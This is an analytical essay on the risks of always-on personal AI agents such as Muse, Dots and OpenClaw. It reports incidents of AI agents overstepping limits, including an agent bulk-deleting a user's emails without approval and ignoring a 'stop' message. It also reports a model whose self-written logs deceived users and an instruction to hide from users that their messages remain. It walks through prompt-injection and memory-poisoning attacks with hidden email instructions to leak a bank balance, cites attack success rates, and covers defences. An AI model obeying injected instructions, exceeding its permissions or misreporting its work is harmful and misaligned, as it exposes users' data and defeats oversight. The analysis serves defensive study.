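The argument from precedent also has a gap, because a problem can be centuries old among human assistants and still be absent from software that runs only on request. Ferreira, who supplies much of the case for something new, classes always-present assistants as delegated agents acting under a standing mandate that the user can revoke. The two views are consistent because the case for something new compares always-on agents with earlier software, while the classification compares them with people. The matched comparison addresses only the difference from software.

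### Four features that could make a difference

Always-on agents have four features that might produce distinct risks. Each would have to cause something that the on-request version, with the same model and access, does not:

- No request bounds the action. This would have to lead to harmful actions that the user would never have requested and that rules and approval requests fail to stop.
- Nobody is watching. OpenClaw's background runs, for instance, do not appear in the chat by default, according to *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026). The lack of an observer would have to let errors last longer or spread further than they do when an on-request agent works unattended on a task its user knows about.
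- Memory accumulates. Notes that the agent takes between tasks would have to cause mistakes or expose information in ways that notes from requested tasks do not.
- Access stands open. Zhu and Cai consider lasting permissions "a qualitatively different risk" from lasting memory, because circumstances can change while the permission remains. Since both versions hold the same permissions, open access would have to cause harm at times when the on-request version would have been idle.

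## Can people oversee an agent that works while they are away?

An always-on agent finds tasks that the user never asked for, so there has to be another way to tell whether the user wants them done. Muse and Dots leave much of that judgment to the user, who can approve actions one at a time, set rules in advance, read a log, or stop the agent.

| | Dots | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | Before purchases and before signing in to a website with a saved login; other actions depend on the user's rules and a separate check | Before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something |
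| Setting rules | Custom Rules, which can block an action or require approval for it | Access settings for each connected app |
| Reading a log | Activity View, which shows background work | An audit trail of past and planned actions |
| Stopping the agent | Pause the dot, or stop or redirect a single task | Disconnect a service or reduce its access |

Dots also have read-only access while they have no task. This is probably the strongest control on unasked work, because it doesn't depend on the user noticing a problem or the model judging well. But a dot can still read a great deal and can presumably write in its own notes, so if it misreads an email, it may save a wrong note. The limit also ends once the dot has a task, and it could then send the wrong invoice.

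From then on, the dot's actions are subject to the user's rules and to what OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls "a separate check before dots act". Muse has a similar check called Sentinel, a second agent that must approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

### What an approval covers

Approval works best for a single action whose details fit on a screen, such as booking a flight with a set date and price. It works less well when one approval allows many later actions. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the sign-in when a dot uses a saved login, but the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. A purchase on that site would still need its own approval, but smaller steps, such as changing a delivery preference, might not.

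The user also depends on the agent to frame the question. Suppose a dot asks, "Send this $500 invoice to the editor?" The user can check the amount and the address, but if the dot overlooked the editor's payment last week, the request won't show it. Approval also can't help when the agent wrongly judges an email unimportant, because the user never receives a request.

These weaknesses also affect on-request agents, but their users have usually just set the task and remember why. An always-on agent may request approval for a task the user has not thought about for weeks, while they are in a meeting or cooking dinner. The user has to work out what the task is before they can judge whether the action is right, and pressing "approve" is quicker.

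### What rules, logs and stop buttons miss

Rules let a user make a decision once instead of every time it comes up. In Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, Amanda Caswell is happy for an AI assistant to find a better deal on her internet bill but sees a big difference between that and signing her up with a new provider. A rule against entering contracts would let the assistant look for deals without letting it sign her up for one.

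Other rules have gaps. A ban on purchases above $50 permits five purchases of $40. A rule that requires approval for emails to clients may not cover declining a client's calendar invitation, although the client gets a message either way. A broader rule, such as "ask before doing anything that reaches another person", closes that gap but produces many more approval requests. Rules also fit proactive work poorly, because people who cannot list every task they want done will have similar trouble listing everything the agent should not do.

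Meta promises "a complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do" for its agent. The list of planned actions gives a user the chance to step in early, but the record of past actions is useful only afterwards. Occasional checks of that record are more likely to catch a repeated mistake than a single one. Suppose a user opens one log entry in ten at random. They have a 10% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs once, such as a bad payment. If a wrong note causes the same mistake 20 times, they have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of seeing it at least once.

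A log should be accurate if the surrounding software records each action as it happens, but a model's summary of its own work can repeat the model's errors or deceive the user, as the scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra regularly did. Even an accurate entry such as "declined Thursday's meeting" does not show which emails the agent failed to consider.

OpenAI tells users that they can pause a dot at any time, and the app's activity view lets them stop or redirect individual tasks, as Ortiz reports. These controls only help once someone notices a problem. If an agent deletes one email a second and its user takes three minutes to see an alert and open the app, the agent will have deleted 180 emails. Pausing it does not restore them, and may leave its access to the mailbox in place for when it resumes. Disconnecting the mailbox takes longer, but the agent will still be without access when it resumes.

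### How closely do people read approval requests?

People tend to pay less attention to each approval request as the requests pile up, which researchers call approval fatigue. The best public figures come from programming agents. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts.

That figure does not by itself show that users are careless. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer at OpenAI approves around 99% of the actions it examines. To measure users' attention, someone would have to mix requests known to be harmful with ordinary ones and count how many the user refuses. Airports test baggage screeners this way by inserting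 images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives better evidence of how habits change with experience. Claude Code has a setting that approves every action automatically. New users turn it on in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

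That seems a reasonable way to supervise a programming agent, though some of the difference may come from which users stay long enough to reach 750 sessions. The approach works badly when the user is away. A programmer with the agent's output on the screen can interrupt it, but someone who is asleep cannot. If that person has also stopped reading approval requests, they are not supervising the agent in either way.

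Human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, gives reasons to expect that people will struggle to oversee such an agent. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

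Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how people supervise automation more directly in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*. Their participants operated a flight simulator while an automatic system watched for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed if the system's reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they did it very well.

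The user of an always-on agent is in a similar position to the busy participants, since the agent is usually right and the user has other things to do. Harmful requests are probably also much rarer than one in 100. Mackworth's result is less relevant, because approval requests come with a notification and the user doesn't have to watch for them. All three experiments also used artificial tasks with little at stake, and people would presumably pay more attention to a request to transfer $5,000 than to a picture of a hammer.

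### Forty requests a day

A hypothetical example shows how much the user's attention matters. Suppose an agent sends 40 approval requests a day, and one in 1,000 would do harm if the user approved it. That makes 14,600 requests a year, about 15 of them harmful. A user who catches 80% of the harmful requests lets about 3 through, while one who catches 30% lets about 10 through. None of these rates comes from data on Muse or Dots.

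If a careful user spends 30 seconds on each request and a careless one spends 3, careful reading takes 20 minutes a day and skimming takes 2, a difference of about 110 hours a year. Over that year, the careful user prevents about seven more harmful actions, or one for roughly every 15 hours of extra reading. Skimming is the sensible choice if a typical harmful action is a badly worded email that takes an hour to put right, but not if one of the seven is likely to be a wrong payment of $20,000. The user doesn't know in advance which kind is coming. Telling people to concentrate harder will not change this calculation much, but sending them fewer requests would.

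### How an agent can lose an instruction

Some users try to avoid both risks and repeated requests by telling the agent at the start what it may not do. But an instruction in the chat can disappear. The surrounding software has to send the relevant history with each call to the model, and a model can take in only a certain amount of text at once. When the history gets too long, the software typically replaces the older messages with a model-written summary, a process engineers call compaction. A summary of 3,000 emails may preserve the senders and deadlines but omit a sentence from the user's first message, such as "don't delete anything until I say so", in which case the model doesn't receive that instruction on the next call.

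In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, said that an OpenClaw agent had deleted her emails without approval. By her account, it had worked well for weeks on a small practice inbox before she let it into her real one. She told it to suggest what to delete or archive, but to do nothing until she approved. It started deleting emails in bulk and carried on after she messaged it from her phone to stop. She wrote that she had to "RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb." Bort (2026) covered the incident for TechCrunch in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok on her inbox*, but could not independently verify what had happened to the emails.

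According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. This fits the facts she gave, but the model may instead have still had the instruction and ignored it. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait, it said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. That reply is weak evidence either way, because her question had just restated the instruction.

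If she was right, the practice inbox gave no warning because it was too small. Text length is measured in tokens, short chunks averaging about three quarters of an English word. Suppose a model can take in 200,000 tokens and an email averages 400. A practice inbox of 100 emails comes to 40,000 tokens and fits easily. An inbox of 3,000 emails comes to 1.2 million, so the software has to condense the history several times. Repeating the small test would not reveal the problem, because the agent would never need to condense anything. Companies' own tests can miss problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a long-running model showed failures that pre-release tests had missed, which led the company to pause internal access.

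Yue had requested the inbox review, so an on-request agent with the same history could have made the same mistake. But an agent that runs for months has more opportunities to lose an instruction. If the software writes one summary a day and each has a 98% chance of preserving the instruction, the chance that it survives a month is about 55%. That figure is also illustrative, and it may be too low, since an instruction that is prominent in one summary will probably appear in the next.

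There are two fairly simple remedies. The software can store standing instructions separately and send them to the model in full on every run, so that no summary can drop them, though the model might still not follow them. A safer option is to withhold permission for the action. An agent with read-only access to an inbox cannot delete anything from it, even if its instructions are lost, but it can't tidy the inbox either.

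Yue's phone messages also show a weakness in stopping an agent by chat. If the software treats "stop" as an ordinary message, the model may not receive it until the current batch of work is over, and then has to interpret it correctly. A dependable stop button has to halt the program that calls the model, and the user has to be able to reach it from anywhere.

### Would rules and automated checks do better?

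Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI argue that constant approval requests can make people less safe. Codex, the company's programming agent, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can run commands and change files. In the default mode, it must ask the user before doing anything outside the sandbox. Many requests are for routine network connections or short scripts, and frustrated users switch to a mode with no restrictions.

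An alternative to manual approval is Auto-review, in which a separate agent approves or refuses actions outside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, Codex takes 10,000 actions, 9,280 of them within the sandbox. The reviewer examines the other 720, approves 713 and refuses 7. Codex finds a safer way to proceed in four of those seven cases and stops to ask the user in the other three. Overall, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than they do with manual approval, so users have more time to read each request properly.

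Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review still catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped. Anthropic reports that a similar check in Claude Code missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

The table applies those rates to the example of 40 requests a day. It compares a user working alone, a check that blocks suspicious actions by itself, and a check that passes four requests a day to the user and approves the rest.

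| Arrangement | Requests the user reads each day | Harmful actions that go through each year |
|---|---|---|
| User reads everything and catches 80% | 40 | 3 |
| User skims everything and catches 30% | 40 | 10 |
| Check blocks 83% of harmful actions by itself | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| Check passes on 4 requests, including 83% of harmful ones; user catches 80% of those | 4 | 5 |
| The same, but the user catches 30% | 4 | 11 |

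On these figures, a check that works alone does about as well as a careful person and far better than a tired one, and it takes none of the user's time. It would also block about 58 harmless actions a year, roughly one a week, which most people could tolerate. With only 52 test cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%, letting through one to four harmful actions a year.

Passing requests on to the user helps only if the user's attention recovers. If they keep skimming, the result is slightly worse than if they skimmed all 40, because they never see the harmful actions that the check missed. Their attention may recover, since reading four requests carefully takes two minutes a day and about one in 120 would be harmful instead of one in 1,000. But Wolfe and colleagues' participants still missed 30% of targets when one image in 100 contained one, so expecting users to catch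 80% of harmful requests may be optimistic.

The bigger doubt is whether the 17% would hold for a personal agent. Dangerous actions in programming often look dangerous, such as deleting a directory or sending a password to an unknown server, and the reviewer can compare each action with what the user asked for. A wrongly declined meeting looks like any other declined meeting, and if the agent acted unasked, there is no request to compare it with. A check would probably miss more of these mistakes. If it missed 70% of all harmful actions, it would do no better than the user who skims.

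Rules and automated checks are useful when the action itself is dangerous. A provider can cap an agent's spending, withhold permission to delete, or use a second model to check for leaked passwords, and these safeguards keep working while the user is asleep. They help less when the danger is that the user did not want the action. If an agent cannot determine whether its user wants to attend a meeting, it still has to ask, and the user is more likely to read the question if it is one of four that day than one of 40.

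## How can outsiders turn an always-on agent against its user?

The checks in Muse and Dots have to handle deliberate attacks as well as honest mistakes. An attacker can sometimes misuse an agent just by sending it something to read, without needing the user's password.

### How a stranger's email becomes an instruction

Suppose a user who is moving house has asked several removal firms for quotes. An email arrives that looks like another quote. The sender has added instructions below the price, in white letters on a white background. They tell any AI that opens the message to look up the customer's latest bank statement and mention the balance in a reply.

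The user can't see the hidden paragraph and is asleep when the agent fetches the new email. If the model treats the paragraph as another instruction, it opens the bank statement and sends a reply that includes the balance, so the attacker gets it without breaking into the mailbox or the bank.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explains why this can work. The model receives the user's instructions and the stranger's email as one sequence of text, and models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Developers can mark the email as outside material and train the model to ignore commands in it. Tarek Sheasha, a vice president at Meta, writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026) that the company trained Muse's model to be aware of prompt injection. Such training should make attacks fail more often, but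 the model still has to interpret the marking and can get it wrong.

Muse asks before it sends an email, so a real attacker would look for a less obvious way to get data out. Willison notes that an agent can leak data by loading an image, or by giving its user a link to click. A web address can contain information, such as a bank balance, and whoever runs the website receives it when the agent or user opens the address.

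### Why always-on agents are exposed

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. The theft in the example needs all three. An agent that reads only public web pages can follow the hidden paragraph's instructions, but it can't open the bank statement. If it reads only documents that its user wrote, the attacker can't slip instructions into them. If it can't contact anyone, it can't send out the balance.

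In the weeks before Willison's article appeared in June 2025, researchers had reported attacks of this kind on products from Microsoft, GitHub and GitLab. Companies promptly fixed almost all the cases he lists, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. That fix is difficult to apply to a general-purpose agent, because much of what people use it for involves sending emails and opening websites.

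The user of an on-request agent can keep the three apart, at least in principle. For example, they can have it summarize their tax papers with web access switched off, then start a fresh task to compare removal firms. An always-on agent can't separate them as easily. To catch a freelancer's forgotten invoice, it has to read both private records and clients' messages, and be able to send something. Dots without a task are read-only, so they can't reply to the fake quote by email, but a dot doing research on the web may still be able to leak information through the addresses it opens.

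Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security* turns Willison's idea into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. Until models can reliably resist prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three abilities in a single session: processing untrusted text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should be supervised. The third ability is broader than the one in Willison's version because an attacker can do harm without stealing anything, such as by making the agent cancel the removal van.

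Muse needs all three to do what Meta advertises, so Meta's own rule requires supervision, either by the user or by other software that can reliably supervise it.

### How often do attacks succeed?

An attack's success rate means little unless the number of attempts is also given. Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe how each new model was tested. The table combines results from the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The security company Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 using only attacks already known to be strong.

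| Model | What the agent was doing | Extra safeguards | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Using software tools | None | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Using software tools | None | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Using software tools | None | 100 | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | None | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | None | 200 | 78.6% |
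| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | Yes | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Programming | None | 200 | 0% |

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, especially after a hundred attempts, so the model seems to resist some attacks however often the attacker repeats them. Still, an attacker who can try ten times is far more likely to succeed than one who can try once.

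How well Opus 4.6 resisted attacks depended heavily on the setting. It never gave way while programming but did in most scenarios when it worked through a screen, and extra safeguards helped only somewhat. A personal agent that reads mail and browses shops seems closer to the screen-based case. I would not rely on the exact percentages, because 78.6% and 57.1% match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, which suggests a small test.

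Some results are much better. Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for Opus 4.5 working in a web browser with newly improved safeguards, but still described that as a meaningful risk.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. Only about 3% of the attempts succeeded (more than 60,000), but most agents carried out most of the forbidden behaviors within 10 to 100 attempts.

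Attackers can also study a particular defence and adapt their attacks until one gets through. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks this way. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. This supports Willison's complaint about products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

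None of these tests covered Muse or Dots, and the newest is ten months old. Newer models are probably harder to fool, but it is difficult to judge how much harder without comparable figures for the complete products, including their checks and approval requests.

### False notes in the agent's memory

An attacker can also use memory poisoning, which means getting the agent to save a false or malicious note that influences later sessions. Suppose the fake quote contains no request, only a statement that the customer has already chosen this firm and agreed to pay by bank transfer. The agent saves this as a fact about the move. When the firm sends an invoice three weeks later, the agent finds a note that supports paying it.

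Neither day looks very suspicious by itself. When the quote arrives, the agent sends no data or money. When the invoice arrives, the quote may already be in the trash, and the agent might describe the payment in its approval request as one the user had agreed to. The user could still refuse, but someone in the middle of a move may not remember which firm they picked.

In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that untrusted content could plant a lasting instruction in ChatGPT's memory, making the Mac app send the user's later conversations to a server Rehberger controlled. OpenAI closed that route. Milder attempts have since appeared on ordinary websites. Microsoft reported in *Manipulating AI Memory for Profit* (2026) that 31 companies had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted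 source. The report does not establish how often this works.

The evidence most relevant to always-on agents comes from *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, the study of OpenClaw's background runs. Researchers built a copy of a social network for AI agents and let agents read posts there during those runs that contained ordinary misinformation but no hidden commands. Under the worst conditions, agents saved the misinformation to long-term memory 91% of the time, and it affected their behavior in later sessions 76% of the time. Everyday rates could be far lower, because these were the highest rates observed and the researchers designed the setting. But the results suggest that filtering out hidden commands would not be enough, because ordinary misinformation can also affect an agent's behavior.

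Meta lets users tell Muse to forget specific things. That helps once a user knows which note is wrong.

### Attacks on OpenClaw and Muse

OpenClaw users can download add-ons called skills, which contain instructions and sometimes code for a particular kind of task. In February 2026, the security firm Koi Security reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had checked were malicious, about one in eight. Most of these listed another program that users had to install first, and that program stole passwords. Because users installed the malware themselves, the attackers didn't need to trick the model into running a malicious command.

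Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, responded with a feature for reporting bad skills. It hides a skill by default once more than three users report it. The feature works only after someone notices the harm, and four hostile accounts could presumably hide a good skill.

Researchers found serious flaws in Muse within two weeks of its release. On September 21, Patrick Wardle, a former US National Security Agency employee, disclosed a flaw in its Mac app. Malicious software already on the computer could change a hidden setting, redirect the audio that Muse was transcribing, and capture the digital token that controls the agent. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, reports that Wardle used a hijacked session to find the location of a linked iPhone. An intruder who had already compromised the Mac could therefore use the agent's token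 to gain access to another device. Meta removed the setting within a day.

Later that month, Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) described another flaw, which could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. An outside researcher had reported it through Meta's bug bounty program, which pays people for finding security problems.

The most thorough attack came from the security firm NebuSec, which published its work on November 20. According to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026), a malicious web page, once Muse opened it, could alter the user's conversations and memories and copy them to an outside server without triggering an approval request. The researchers then combined a flaw in Muse's browser with one in Linux, the operating system it runs on, and took over the whole virtual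 machine.

NebuSec did this in a laboratory, not to real users. It says Muse's team has since fixed every weakness it described. Meta has not confirmed the fixes or commented. It is unknown whether anyone else used the flaws before the reported fixes.

### What Muse's defences stop

Meta designed Muse assuming that some attacks will fool the model, so most of its defences limit what a fooled agent can do. Suppose the agent has read the fake quote and is about to obey it.

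Before the agent acts, the attack must first get past a separate set of models. Sheasha describes these as inspecting the text going into and out of Muse's main model, partly to spot prompt injection. They may detect the hidden paragraph, but if the attacker has found a wording that they miss, the agent carries on.

The next defence is isolation. Each user has a separate virtual machine, so a hijacked agent should not be able to reach anyone else's data. Inside that machine, the agent works in a closed-off area that Meta calls a cell. Even a program with full control of the cell has only ordinary rights outside it, where Meta keeps the more sensitive services. Isolation does not protect the bank statement if the user has allowed Muse to open it.

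Muse also cannot see its user's passwords. They are stored securely outside the cell, and the system lets the agent log in without seeing them. An attacker who controls the agent therefore can't simply copy the bank password and use it next month from another computer. But the attacker may not need the password, because the agent can already open the account.

Payments have a similar safeguard. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that Link, Stripe's payment service, generates a card number that works only once. A dishonest shop can't charge it again or sell it. The single-use number does not help if the agent persuades its user to approve a purchase of something worthless.

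Finally, the reply has to get past Sentinel, the second agent, which controls what leaves the machine. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026), Sentinel checks whether a policy already permits the action. If none does, it asks the user. David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta, says these requests go straight to the user without passing through Muse's model. Otherwise, a hijacked model could rewrite "Send your bank balance to this address?" as "Reply to the removal firm?"

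Sentinel is probably the best of these defences against the fake quote, since it doesn't depend on the main model detecting the trick. But existing permissions can weaken it. If the user once gave Muse general permission to answer removal firms, the reply may go through. Sentinel also does little against a false note, because saving one sends nothing to the internet.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves |
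|---|---|---|
| Inspecting text for injected commands | Attacks it recognizes | New wordings and plausible lies |
| Separate virtual machines | A hijacked agent reaching other users | Theft of its own user's data |
| Hidden passwords | Copying a password for later use | Misuse of accounts the agent can open |
| One-time card numbers | Repeat charges and resale of the number | A bad purchase that the user approves |
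| Sentinel | Sending data or acting online without permission | Anything an existing permission covers, and false notes |

Sentinel and the password store run on the same virtual machine as the agent, and both rely on Linux to keep them separate from it. Once NebuSec's researchers had broken Linux's protection, they could reach both. NebuSec says that each control worked as designed and that the attack still succeeded. However, the researchers did not reach the shared server underneath or any other user's machine, so an attacker would have had to compromise users one at a time. Moving Sentinel to a separate computer might have kept it out of reach, but it would add cost and delay, and the user's data would have to pass through another system.

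Meta does not claim its defences are complete. Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", but expects them to be rarer and less damaging than they would otherwise be. He also admits that when Meta's own staff first let the agent run unattended with their inboxes and calendars, it did not always go as planned. The company now pays up to $300,000 for a valid security report, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. These rewards suggest that Meta considers such attacks possible.

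OpenAI lists similar protections for Dots, including secure sign-ins.

### Could labels do better?

Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* proposes a defence that doesn't require anyone to recognize an attack. The software labels each piece of data according to where it came from and who may see it, then applies fixed rules based on those labels. One rule could bar untrusted text from influencing important actions, and another could restrict private data to people already entitled to see it. Because the model's judgment plays no part in these rules, an attacker can't get around them by persuading the model.

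The first rule would stop the removal firm's email from triggering a payment. The second would stop the agent from sending the firm the user's bank balance, however persuasive the email. Labels could also protect against the false note, provided the note keeps the label of the email it came from. If the agent loses the label when it summarizes the email, it will treat the stranger's claim as information from the user.

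Much of what people want from an always-on agent requires letting outside text influence important actions. An airline's email about a cancelled flight is untrusted text, and so is a client's request to move a meeting. A strict rule against such influence would block the agent from acting on either, or would send the user an approval request each time. Microsoft says the system needs to ask only when it really matters, and that the request can show where the untrusted information came from. "A sender you have never written to wants this payment" would be more useful than "Approve payment?", but a user who deals with strangers all day would still get a lot of requests.

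### What continuous running adds

An on-request agent with the same model and access will read the fake quote only if a task requires it, such as comparing quotes for the user. An always-on agent that checks all new mail will read it without being asked, so the attacker only has to get an email past the spam filter and doesn't need to guess what the user might ask for.

The benchmark's figures for Opus 4.5 give a rough idea of the difference. If an attacker sends ten differently worded messages, the attacker succeeds about 34% of the time against an always-on agent that reads all ten, and about 5% of the time against an on-request agent that opens only one. The real gap could be smaller, because ten odd emails may alert the user or the mail provider, and an attacker who can't see how the agent responds learns less from each failure than a tester does. The gap disappears if the user asks the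 on-request agent to go through the whole inbox.

The user's absence adds risk only when the agent can act without approval, because other actions wait until the user wakes up. Someone watching the agent compare quotes might wonder why it had opened a bank statement, and stop it. If the same thing happens at 3:00 a.m. and the user doesn't look at the log until 7:30, the attacker has had four and a half hours to use whatever leaked. On-request agents carry some of this risk too, since people often leave them to work alone.

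Continuous running seems to add most to the risk from false notes. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes runs 336 times a week, and a planted note could affect any of those runs, compared with five for an on-request agent given five tasks a week. The always-on agent can also pick up the note during work that the user never requested and may never check. In OpenClaw, background runs shared a session with the user's conversations, so something the agent read overnight could affect its answers the next morning. Without background runs, the agent would have read the same content only if a task had led it there.

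This part of the problem may be fairly easy to reduce. An agent could do its background reading in a separate session and hold any new notes apart, with their sources attached, until the user confirms them or a trusted record supports them. It would then hold the removal firm's claim as unconfirmed, labelled "from an email by an unknown sender". The agent would learn more slowly, and the user would have another list to check.

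## What does the agent learn about its user, and who can use it?

An always-on agent reads widely enough to find tasks its user forgot to mention, so it can also infer facts the user chose not to tell it.

### How separate records add up

Suppose an employee is looking for a new job and hasn't told anyone at work or her agent. Over two weeks, the agent sees three midday blocks on her calendar labeled only "appointment". It also sees that she bought a formal jacket, although she works from home, and that she messaged a former manager to ask if they could talk on the phone.

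Each of these has an innocent explanation, such as a dentist, a wedding or an old friendship, but together they point to job interviews. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how strongly. If 5% of employees like her are interviewing in a given month, the odds that she is interviewing are 1 to 19 before counting the clues. Each clue multiplies the odds by how much more common it is among people who are interviewing than among people who aren't.

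| What the agent has read | How much more common the clue is among people interviewing | Chance that she is interviewing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 5% |
| Calendar only | 4 times | 17% |
| Purchases only | 5 times | 21% |
| Messages only | 6 times | 24% |
| All of them | 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 times | 86% |

The inputs are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the clues have nothing else in common. A wedding could explain both the jacket and some of the appointments. If that overlap cut the combined factor from 120 to 40, the chance would be 68%. A language model doesn't normally do this calculation, but it can reach the same conclusion by reading the records together.

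Users give permission one service at a time. This employee had a sensible reason to connect her calendar, shopping and messages, but she was never asked whether the agent could know about her job search. Disconnecting her messages would lower the estimate only to 51%, still ten times the starting figure.

The guess can also be wrong, since an 86% probability means that about one in seven people with these records is not interviewing. If the agent saves "looking for a new job" as a fact, it could suggest preparing for Thursday's interview while she is sharing her screen with her boss, which would be awkward whether or not she is looking for a job.

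An on-request agent with the same access could draw the same conclusion, but only if a task led it to read all these records. An always-on agent reads them routinely and may keep the conclusion for months.

### What Muse writes down

Meta has told Muse to make inferences of this kind. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the agent's internal instructions, which tell it to work out users' goals, including those they "have not said out loud." Muse updates its pages on the user and on people who appear in the user's chats and emails every hour, and analyzes the day's conversations each night.

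Muse also notes which suggestions get a response. TIME found this example in one of Muse's prompts: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." The example shows the agent what a useful note looks like and doesn't describe a real person. Muse's instructions are good evidence of what Meta wants it to do, but not of how accurate or detailed its notes are.

A Meta spokesperson did not dispute the findings. The company said Muse remembers what matters most to its users, including information about others that they choose to share, so that it can be helpful. That fairly describes a dietary restriction someone has typed into a chat, but not an unspoken goal, which the user has not chosen to share. Still, an agent that never guessed at such goals would be much less useful. Someone who has just entered a marathon, for example, may be glad to get a training plan without asking.

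Users can read all this, which counts strongly in Meta's favor. Muse keeps its instructions and notes in files that anyone can open in the app's file browser, and users can ask for a copy. David Singleton of Meta wrote that the company wants people to see the files Muse writes "while it thinks about how to serve you better". Few companies let customers read the working notes kept about them, and TIME could examine the instructions only because Meta left them open.

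According to TIME, most users probably don't know about the files. Reading them would also take time. If an agent added 200 words an hour, its user would need about 20 minutes a day to check the 4,800 new words.

Some of what Muse learns is meant to leave the user's virtual machine. According to the instructions, agents on different machines "teach each other through shared lessons", after removing names and other identifying details. A lesson might be about when nudges are most persuasive. Meta says each virtual machine is isolated from other people's agents, and told TIME that it uses the lessons to improve the product as a whole instead of passing them directly between machines. Sharing lessons can be compatible with this isolation, because Meta can use what one agent learns to improve others without letting them open its files.

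How much a lesson reveals about a person depends on its content. "Short reminders work better in the evening" reveals nothing about anyone, but "A cardiologist in a small town ignored reminders during her divorce" could identify someone without naming her. The agent itself removes the identifying details, and it can miss some.

### What happens when a user says "forget"

Meta told TIME that users stay in control because they can always tell Muse to forget specific things. Even then, the user's original message may stay in the chat. Muse's instructions appear to include the line "Do not tell the user that their original messages may remain visible".

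When a user asks an agent to forget one detail, keeping the chat that contains it is defensible, since many people would be annoyed if the request erased a whole conversation. It is much harder to justify concealing from the user that the chat remains. Someone who asks an agent to forget a medical diagnosis probably wants the message gone too, and could delete it if they knew it was there.

Inferred facts are even harder to remove. Suppose the job seeker tells her agent to forget that she is interviewing, and it deletes the note. Her calendar, her purchases and her message to the former manager are still there, so the agent could infer the same thing at the next update. It could keep a note not to infer that she is looking for a job, but that would record the fact she wanted removed. She could disconnect the accounts, but then the agent could no longer help with them.

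### Who can reach the data?

Meta's policies do not allow its staff to look inside a user's virtual machine, but SiliconANGLE reports that Singleton told WIRED the company technically could. Users therefore depend on Meta to keep this policy and enforce it. Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant quoted in ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), would not trust Meta with so much access because of its record with user data. Meta had agreed to a reported $18 billion privacy settlement a few weeks before the launch, and in late September a New Mexico jury found that it had misled users about how it handled their data.

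According to Sheasha, Muse sends limited data out of the virtual machine in normal use, for the model to process and for telemetry (technical reports on how the software is running).

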